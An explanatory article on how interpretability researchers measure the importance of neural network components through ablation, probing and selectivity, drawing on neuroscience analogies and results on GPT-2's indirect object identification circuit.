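# Measuring the importance of features and parameters in neural networks without overstating what they do

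## What it means for a part of a network to matter

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers instead of a programmer. It adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good, and the resulting system works without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how by studying the computation inside the network, and much of the work is measuring which parts matter. Researchers delete a part and see what breaks, replace its value with the one it had on a different input, or use gradients (rates of change) to compute how strongly the output would respond to a small change. Each procedure gives an importance measure, a number meant to express how much some part of the network, or some aspect of its input, contributes to a behaviour.

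Importance scores are useful, but people routinely read too much into them. If removing a part ruins a behaviour, then the behaviour depends on that part. The score doesn't establish what the part does, because several explanations usually fit the same score. Neurologists faced this problem with brain damage long before anyone had an artificial network to study.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. A fixed formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit.

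A common test model is GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. For every token position, it keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream, which at the start encodes only the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. If *x* is the stream before an attention step and *h*₁ to *h*₁₂ are that layer's twelve attention heads, the stream afterwards is *x* + *h*₁(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*). Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output. After a rescaling step, a final matrix converts that sum into logits.

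An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights for that position and all earlier ones (it "attends" most to the positions with the largest weights), takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from all of them, and adds the result to the stream. One pair of learned matrices determines where the head attends, and another pair determines what it adds. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer that follows the heads consists of neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector, which it adds to the stream.

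The learned numbers in these matrices are the parameters, or weights, and they stay the same for every text. An activation is the value that a part takes on a particular text. Researchers also study directions, which are patterns across the 768 numbers of the stream. A direction's activation is the inner product of the stream with that pattern. Networks often seem to represent a property of the text along a direction that no single neuron matches. Here, "feature" can mean either the property itself (say, that a name occurs twice) or the direction that appears to represent it. "Component" means anything in the network that a researcher can single out, from one neuron to a whole layer.

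### A running example

A competent reader would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification. They chose it because people can state its solution in one line: predict whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

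Their main measure is the logit difference, which for the sentence above is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". By the softmax formula, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the same task, probably because it uses a stricter rule that the right name must beat every other token in the vocabulary.

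The choice of measure partly determines what counts as important. Suppose a head raises the logits of names in general after "gave the apple to", and raises "John" and "Mary" equally. If we measure importance by the head's effect on the difference between those two logits, the increases cancel and the head scores zero, even though the model might have output "the" without it.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the task. A circuit is a subset of components and their connections that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. This one contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. On the running sentence, it would work roughly as follows. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "Mary", detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) pick up that signal and reduce the attention that the name mover heads give to "Mary".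 The name movers therefore attend to "John" and copy the attended name into the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads outside the circuit and left the MLP layers intact, 87% of the logit difference remained.

### Information, dependence and operation

Someone who points at one of these heads and says that it matters could have any of three questions in mind.

- What information does the head carry? One can train a small classifier on its activations and see whether the name of the giver is recoverable from them.
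- Does the output depend on the head? One can replace its activation with a value that says nothing about the current sentence, a procedure known as ablation, and see whether the logit difference falls.
- What operation does the head perform? An answer states what it takes as input, what it computes, and what later components do with the result.

A component has causal influence if altering it changes the output. Its functional role is the operation it performs. Carrying information does not guarantee that a component has either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad stretches of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

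A radio illustrates the difference between a part's influence and its role. Removing the power supply stops the music, so by that test it matters as much as any other part. But it only provides current to the parts that select the station and decode the signal, and it could provide the same current to a different device. An experimenter who knew nothing about electronics, and observed only that removing either part stopped the music, could not tell the power supply from the tuner.

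The psychologist Richard Gregory used the radio for a related warning, which he repeated in an interview for Web of Stories. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but that does not mean the part's function was to suppress howling. The removal leaves a different system, in which every other part works under changed conditions, and that system produces the howl.

Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still identified indirect objects well in every case except the first layer. That layer may help with this task specifically, but it seems at least as likely that it prepares every token for all later components, whatever the task, so that removing it would damage almost anything the model does. A drop in logit difference cannot distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP layers to later work. The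 other eleven layers also matter, because the model can no longer do the task when all eleven are knocked out at once.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues make the distinction between causal influence and functional role one of five principles for inferring mechanisms from experiments on networks. They call the first causal relevance, and ablating or altering a component can establish it by showing that the behaviour changes when the component does. They call the second causal role, meaning what the component computes, and a single intervention effect may fit several accounts of it. Their main example comes from songbirds.

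An adult male zebra finch sings one learned courtship song, nearly the same each time. A small brain region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the song's timing. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues disabled Nif in two ways in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). They injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons into the Nif of five birds. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like the babbling of juveniles. They also permanently destroyed Nif in five birds with a toxin. These birds resumed singing two days after surgery, and their songs resembled those from before it.

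Nif therefore appears essential to song when it is silenced temporarily, but not when it is permanently destroyed. To find out why, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four birds where the lesion succeeded, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped sharply at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and by the third, HVC activity differed from its pattern before the lesion by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. Larger lesions disturbed HVC more at first. The sudden loss of input from Nif had disrupted HVC, which then recovered. Relearning cannot explain the recovery, since birds with lesions on both sides regained their songs without singing in between. A simulation in which HVC neurons readjust their own excitability reproduced the disruption and recovery,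 though Otchy and colleagues do not exclude other mechanisms.

They propose calling a region permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the region's activity at the time but gets no essential information or computation from it. A region is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif looks permissive for singing a learned song, much like the power supply in the radio. It may well be instructive for learning the song, since it passes on what the young bird hears.

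Artificial networks differ from brains in a way that makes things worse for the experimenter. A brain readjusts over hours and days, but a trained network's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again. An ordinary ablation therefore resembles the temporary silencing that made Nif look essential. Networks do show a faster kind of compensation. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads within the same run, by an amount that varied from input to input. Disturbance downstream inflates the measured effect of a removal and compensation shrinks it, so the final measurement combines both. Hu and colleagues advise stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then deriving from it which internal quantities an intervention should change and which should stay the same.

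### What philosophers mean by a function

All this assumes that components have roles. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the account of roles that best suits interpretability. It holds that scientists ascribe functions when they explain a capacity of a whole system by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts. Relative to an account *A* of how a system *s* does ψ, the function of a part *x* is to do φ if *x* is capable of φ in *s*, and if *A* adequately explains the system's capacity for ψ in part by appeal to that capability. On an assembly line, each worker's function is what we cite about that worker when we explain how the line makes its product. A heart pumps and also makes noise. Pumping is its function because it helps explain how the body transports food and oxygen, while the noise isn't needed to explain any such capacity.

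Cummins's account of function has two consequences for ablation. First, a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the whole, so a worker who contributes nothing to one product may have a function in making another. Second, a part can have a function without being necessary. Cummins's left kidney has the function of clearing waste from his blood, although in normal circumstances the right one would suffice, so removing the left would have almost no visible effect. Similarly, if two heads in a network do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, even though both have that function.

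Cummins also says that such an explanation is worth having when the capacities of the parts are less sophisticated than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, so that the way the parts fit together explains much of what the whole can do. This is a good test for claims about networks. "This head copies whatever name it attends to" passes, but "This head helps the model to predict the indirect object" fails because it credits the part with a share of the capacity that needed explaining.

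Cummins's account gives little guidance on which parts belong in the explanation. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* illustrates the distinction with a car, whose engine and gas tank are components of the mechanism by which it accelerates, while its mud-flaps are not. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposes mutual manipulability as the criterion. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if one can change the behaviour by intervening on the part, and can also change the part's activity by intervening on the behaviour. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his example of blood flow in the brain. It rises during mental tasks, but preventing the rise does not stop anyone from performing them, so Craver excludes it from the mechanism.

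Baumgartner and Casini object to the mutual manipulability criterion because nobody can intervene cleanly on a whole behaviour, since anything that changes the whole also directly changes some of its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded with a revised version in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, which treats the behaviour as a path from an input to an output and looks for what lies causally between them. An experimenter triggers the input while blocking the part, stimulates the part alone, and triggers the input while recording the part, then checks that the part's activity was of the same kind and size in all three. Baumgartner and Casini reply that this test can show that a part belongs but never that it does not. Kidneys are a problem for this version too, and Craver and colleagues offer their test only as a sufficient condition.

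Researchers studying networks don't need to settle the dispute. Craver and colleagues insist that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something (there is no such thing as "the mechanism of the worm"). Similarly, an attention head has no importance in general, only importance for a behaviour under some measure. Ablation tests only whether the part affects the behaviour. The test in the other direction is whether the part's activity changes when the task does. A radio's power supply would arguably fail this second test for selecting a station, because it delivers the same current whatever the station. Passing both tests shows only that a part belongs to the mechanism, not what it does there, since the tuner and the amplifier both pass but do quite different things.

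### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Nobody knows beforehand what each part of a brain or a trained network does, so it is hard to tell how wrong an inference from removing a part can be. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari game console. They used a simulation accurate down to each of its 3,510 transistors, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

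They lesioned every transistor in turn and asked of each game whether the system still got far enough to draw the first frame. The lesion was not strictly a removal, since they forced the transistor's input high and so left it stuck in the "on" state. For 1,560 transistors the lesion stopped all three games. For 200 it stopped two of them, for 186 exactly one, and for 1,565 none. (The published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

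By the usual logic of lesion studies, the 186 transistors, about one in twenty, are each necessary for a single game, and Jonas and Kording consider whether they have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". They then call the finding grossly misleading, because transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, and every program that adds uses the adder. Suppose a transistor matters only when a sum carries over into one particular binary digit. If the opening instructions of Donkey Kong include such a sum and those of the other two games do not, the transistor will appear specific to Donkey Kong in the lesion test. That label may no longer hold if someone rewrites a few lines of the game or tests a fourth one. The dependence is real in each case, but it reflects both what the transistor does and which instructions the game runs, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

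The 1,565 harmless lesions also don't show that those transistors do nothing, because the test ended at the first frame and would have missed a fault that surfaced a minute into play. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat one arithmetic operation at every step, so that the behaviour depended on a single function. Interpretability researchers prefer narrow tasks like indirect object identification for the same reason, although even that task requires the model to do many things besides choosing between two names.

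Unlike the 6502, which engineers designed as a general-purpose machine, a trained network might have parts that really do specialise. Hu and colleagues mention units with a readable meaning whose manipulation changed a network's behaviour correspondingly. The 6502 example shows that we can't safely infer that a part is for a behaviour just because only that behaviour needs it. It doesn't show how often that conclusion is true.

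Some heads in the circuit described by Wang and colleagues are induction heads, which researchers had already studied on other texts. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, these heads make B more likely as the next token. That continuation would be useless in the sentence about Mary and John. The circuit instead uses the induction heads to signal where the repeated name first appeared, and the S-inhibition heads pass that signal on. A researcher who knew the induction heads only from ablations on this task might well have mislabelled them as indirect-object heads.

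## What a unit responds to and whether the network needs it

Researchers can also label a component without altering it, by recording when it is active. In 2017, Radford and colleagues did this with a network that predicts text and found one unit, now famous as the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether the writing was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the unit, and Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects on performance as equivocal in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020).

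Evidence about what units respond to is correlational, because it shows only that activations and a property of the input vary together. Researchers mostly get it by measuring how selective single units are, or by training a classifier, called a probe, on the activations of many units at once.

### How selective a unit is

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience for networks that classify images. Their units are single neurons or, in convolutional networks (which slide small filters across the picture), feature maps, meaning the whole grid of values that one filter produces. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these class averages and μ_rest is the average over all other classes, then

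selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Activations in these networks can't be negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average activation in every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and so does a unit that averages 0.003 and 0.001, because the index ignores how strongly the unit responds.

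A unit can score lower on the index than another unit and still carry more information about the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that responds equally to five of them and never to the others scores only 0.38, but it carries one bit about the class because it halves the possibilities. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, the maximum, but carries less than half a bit. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

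### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, with its weights fixed, and stores the vector of activations *h* for each input. For a property with two values, such as past or present tense, a linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *b* and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit these probabilities to the labels. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the property can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations, and *w* gives a direction along which the property varies.

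Most researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might learn the property itself. *Pareto Probing* (2020) notes that the classifier's high accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the network had encoded. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on a version of the task with arbitrary labels, and subtract its accuracy there from the accuracy on the real task. They call the difference "selectivity", but it is unrelated to the selectivity index above. This control helps establish that the information is in the activations, but it doesn't test whether later parts of the network use it.

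### Removing selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the error on test images grew.

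They compared the two rankings, by selectivity and by damage, with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and −1 if one reverses the other. In the digit network the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage when removed. Early layers produced nearly all of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

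Class selectivity is uninformative in early layers, perhaps because these layers tend to detect edges and textures that many classes share. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing units without that preference. Morcos and colleagues had said that their result might not extend from classes to simpler features.

Average accuracy over all classes can also hide losses on individual classes. Zhou and colleagues found that removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. The classes that lost accuracy were not always the ones the units responded to most strongly.

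### Removing many units together

Removing units one at a time can miss the importance of those that duplicate each other. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore ranked neurons by mutual information and by their own selectivity measure, then removed more and more neurons from one end of each ranking. They used small fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.

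When all the neurons in a digit-recognition network were ranked together, removing those with the least information about the class did more damage than removing neurons at random, much as Morcos and colleagues would have predicted. Within a single layer, removing the most informative neurons usually did the most damage. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. First-layer neurons individually carry little information about the class, but the later layers depend on them. Second-layer neurons carry a lot, but many of them duplicate each other.

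Simpson's paradox can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still negative in the early layers of Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks when they computed it layer by layer. Those networks were convolutional and used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations. Amjad and colleagues did not test convolutional networks and found only a weak relationship where they used batch normalisation. So within a layer, selectivity seems to be a fair guide to importance in some networks and a poor one in others.

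Amjad and colleagues also give a case in which any score for single neurons fails. Suppose two neurons are each on for half of the inputs in each class, and an input is a "cat" exactly when only one of them is on. Neither neuron alone carries information about the class, but together they determine it. Something similar may happen in brains. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the details of a task after excluding every individually selective neuron.

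### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network had to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training objective to

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity),

where the mean covers all convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

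They trained an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was no different from an ordinary network's. Rewarding selectivity with positive α lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at α = 5. On CIFAR-10, a different network lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when they cut its selectivity by a factor of 20.

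A network might avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums of units. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty grew, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiment shows that a network can classify images well with little class selectivity in its units. But the penalty produces a different network with a different solution, so an ordinary network may still use its selective units.

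Training may produce selective units that the finished network can do without because those units matter more early on. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell within a few passes in all but the last of the network's four main blocks. In two of the three earlier blocks, removing selective units did more damage during this first phase than later, though removing random units did even more. In the last block, selective units mattered more than random ones throughout training.

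When Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity from the start of training, the network was clearly less accurate, but starting the penalty after five passes through the data had little effect on accuracy. They conclude that the selective units in the earlier blocks remain from an earlier stage of training when they were useful. On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, a penalty from the start had improved accuracy. The difference may come from the size of the network or the dataset.

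### Comparing probes with ablations

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, applied probes and ablations to the same groups of units in four well-known image networks. For each layer and each class of image, they plotted every unit by its selectivity for the class and its average activation over all images. They divided the plot into 16 cells with equal numbers of units. For each cell, they trained a linear probe to recognise the class from those units alone. They then set the same units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

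The probes performed best on cells at both extremes of selectivity, including units that respond to almost everything *except* the class. Ablation did the most damage in the cell whose units were both highly selective and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing that cell lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Removing the units that prefer other classes had no such effect, even though probes could decode the class from them.

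Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes pick out some of the units that matter but do not isolate them. That seems right, but their ablation test is also biased. They measured damage on images of the class in question, and units that respond more strongly to other classes already have relatively low activations on those images. Setting such a unit to zero changes little, even if later layers use its low activation as evidence. Zeroing a very active unit is a larger intervention than zeroing a weakly active one, which may explain part of the effect of activity.

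### Why a network may not use what a probe can read

A little linear algebra shows how information can be present and unused. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations *h* by a matrix *W*, and *v* is a direction for which *Wv* = 0. Adding any multiple of *v* to *h* leaves *Wh* unchanged. If the position of *h* along *v* encodes tense, a probe can read the tense perfectly while the next layer is blind to it. (In a transformer, every later component that reads the residual stream would have to ignore *v*.)

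Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for such unused information in networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Then they froze the networks and trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present. For one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Probing for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural gave similar results. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words it was tested on did not appear in its training data.

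Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the input vectors for single words, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a network of the same design from random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded properties that varied randomly with respect to the right answer.

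One can go further and delete the information about a property from a network's activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, subtracted the component along the probe's direction from every activation, and repeated this with new probes until no new linear probe could recover the property. They then ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations to get its predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions worsened when that property was removed.

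A successful probe, like a high selectivity score, supports a hypothesis about what information the activations contain, but not a claim that the network uses that information. Deleting the information tests whether the network uses it, but imperfectly. Deletion may leave behind information that only a nonlinear probe could find, and it also removes anything else encoded along the deleted directions. Elazar and colleagues compared the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions, which controls for the amount removed but not for related properties removed along with the target.

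### Selective units in recent work

The earlier experiments used image classifiers and language models that are now old, but later work has found the same difficulty. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes units in a language model that distinguish function words such as "the" from content words. Removing one of these units changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a negligible amount. The model did use the distinction, but training had spread it over many units. The paper recommends removing the direction these units share instead of a single unit.

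Some groups of selective units do matter for recognition. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in image models, and found that removing each group impaired recognition in a different way. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that develops clusters of selective units resembling those in the human cortex. Suppressing the 10% of units in its vision component that were most selective for faces impaired face recognition, and artificially activating such units biased the model towards reporting faces.

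Which units count as face-selective depends on the pictures used to find them. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Murty (2026) ran 35 trained image models on picture sets that neuroscientists use to locate face, body and scene regions in the brain. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. Every model had such units, but different picture sets identified very different ones. The face-selective units also distinguished human faces from animal faces more sharply than the face region of the human brain does.

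Dipani and Murty then removed the selective units and used the remaining ones to predict activity in human brains. The predictions were nearly as good as before, whereas predictions from the selective units alone were much worse. Hu and colleagues, who include Murty, cite this study as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's importance for a task. But the removal experiment measured how well the models' units predict brain activity. It did not test how well the models recognise faces without the selective units.

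## Removing a part: how the replacement value changes the result

Many of the experiments above removed a unit by setting its activation to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues set the heads outside their circuit to average values. Later layers always receive some number from a part, so a researcher can only remove a value by replacing it with another. The replacement can determine whether the same neurons look essential or irrelevant.

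### The ablation loss gap

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the different kinds of ablation on a common scale, which they call the ablation loss gap. Write *A*(*x*) for a part's normal value on an input *x*, *M*(*x*) for the model's output, and *M*(*x*, *a*) for the output when a researcher sets the part to *a* and lets everything after it run as usual. For a replacement value *R*, the gap is

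Δ = E[ *L*(*M*(*X*, *R*), *M*(*X*)) ],

where E means the average over inputs *X* from the task (and over *R*, if it is random), and *L* measures how far the altered output is from the original one. For language models, Li and Janson use the KL divergence. This is the sum over all tokens of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the intact model's probability for the token and *q* is the altered model's.

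The gap compares the altered model's predictions with the intact model's, not with the correct answers. Removing a part that lowers accuracy still changes the predictions, so that part has a positive gap too. The KL divergence covers every token, so it can change when a head that raises both names' logits equally is removed, even though the logit difference stays the same.

### What each replacement deletes and keeps

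A part's value on an input *x* is the sum of two terms, *A*(*x*) = μ + *d*(*x*), where μ is the part's average over the task's inputs and *d*(*x*) is its deviation from that average on *x*. Because μ is the same for every input, any information the part carries about which input the model is processing must be in *d*(*x*).

Zero ablation sets the part to 0, which deletes both terms. In a transformer, this is equivalent to removing the part, because parts only add to the residual stream (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). But the later layers learned to work with a part whose values centre on μ, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for those layers.

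Mean ablation replaces the part's output with its mean, μ. This removes *d*(*x*), the variation across inputs, and leaves a fixed bias. The value of μ depends on which inputs are averaged. If every sentence in the dataset describes someone giving something to a person, μ keeps any signal that a name should come next. Averages can also leak information about the specific input. Li and Janson average separately at each token position, but only the longest sentences reach the last positions, so an average there would partly identify the sentence. They pool the late positions to prevent this.

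The average may also be a value that the part never takes. Suppose a part outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only the square of that output. The square is always 1, so the part's variation makes no difference to any prediction. Mean ablation sets the part to 0, which changes the square from 1 to 0 and may make the predictions much worse.

Resample ablation would do no harm here. It replaces the part's value with *A*(*x*′), its value on another input drawn at random from the same task. This keeps μ but replaces *d*(*x*) with *d*(*x*′), so the new value is always realistic but belongs to the wrong input. Resampling also moves the part further than mean ablation does. If σ² is the average squared size of *d*(*x*), the average squared distance between the old and new values is σ² for mean ablation, 2σ² for resampling and |μ|² + σ² for zeroing.

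Counterfactual ablation replaces a part's value with its value on a matched input that differs from *x* only in what matters for the task. For indirect object identification, Li and Janson replace the names in each sentence with other random names, following Wang and colleagues. This removes information about who is who but keeps what the two sentences share, such as the grammar, the place and the object. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the new value depends on *x*. In a total ablation, such as zeroing, mean ablation or resampling, the new value is statistically independent of *x*. Adding random noise to a part's value is also partial, because some of the original value remains. Counterfactual mean ablation, which uses the average over the altered sentences, is total.

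Counterfactual ablation requires pairs of inputs that line up token by token, and many tasks do not provide them. To study negation, a researcher might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so most positions would receive activations from a neighbouring word.

### Lost information and false information

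A replacement can damage predictions in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information. The new value may lead the model to process *x* as if it were some other input, or it may conflict with information from the remaining parts and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

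Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has only two possible inputs, *x* and *x*′, and distinguishes them through a single part. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on *x* and (0, 1) on *x*′. If the part's information disappeared while the model processed *x*, one would expect the output (0.5, 0.5), which has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the original. If a researcher replaces the part's value on *x* with its value on *x*′, the output is (0, 1) and the divergence is infinite. The model loses the same information in both cases, but in the second the inserted value also falsely indicates that the input is *x*′.

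Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found something very similar in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They used a language model that can name a famous athlete's sport, choosing from football, baseball and basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as with random guessing. When they instead replaced its activations with those from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because the other athlete always played a different sport.

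Zeroing can insert false information too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help language models to judge whether a statement is true. They paired each statement *x* with a partner *x*′ that differs in one fact and has the opposite truth value. They then placed every possible replacement value *v* on a single scale,

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*A*(*x*′) − *A*(*x*)),

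where *m* is the midpoint between *A*(*x*) and *A*(*x*′). The neuron's normal value has λ = 1, the partner's value has λ = −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, has λ = 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −9, so zeroing does not remove the signal but reverses it at nine times its normal strength. On the false statement the same zero gives λ = +9, which exaggerates the correct signal.

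The damage need not be nine times as large, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the effects level off beyond λ = −1. Mean ablation gives a λ near 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 for a pair whose two activations are close together. With all of these methods, the strength of the intervention on each input depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice.

One way to make zero a neutral replacement value is to train the network with dropout, which sets random parts to zero so that later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson object that this produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also encourages the network to spread each computation over many parts, which makes the computation harder to locate.

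### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson want a measure of deletion alone, so they look for the replacement that causes the least spoofing. Their method, optimal ablation, sets the part to the constant

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[ *L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*)) ].

They prove that no total ablation can have a smaller gap than Δ_opt. Let *g*(*a*) be the gap when the part takes the constant value *a* on every input, and let *a*\* be the value that minimizes *g*. Suppose a method chooses the replacement value *R* independently of the input. Choosing *R* = *a* then leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so the gap given that choice is *g*(*a*). Averaging over all choices of *R* gives Δ = E[*g*(*R*)]. An average of values of *g* cannot be lower than the minimum of *g*, so Δ ≥ *g*(*a*\*) = Δ_opt.

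The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement value depends on the input. The method could in principle have a smaller gap, since that value may still contain useful information about *x*.

Every total ablation deletes all the information the part carries about the input. If a total ablation has a larger gap than optimal ablation, Li and Janson attribute the whole excess, Δ − Δ_opt, to spoofing. A good constant might convey that nothing is known about the input, or it might be a compromise that suits many inputs moderately well.

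No formula gives *a*\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the loss. The mean is already optimal if the output depends linearly on the part's value and *L* is the squared distance between outputs. Otherwise, the mean can be arbitrarily bad. In the example with the squared number, the optimal constant is +1 or −1, and the gap is zero.

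### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson measured the gaps of all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
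| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

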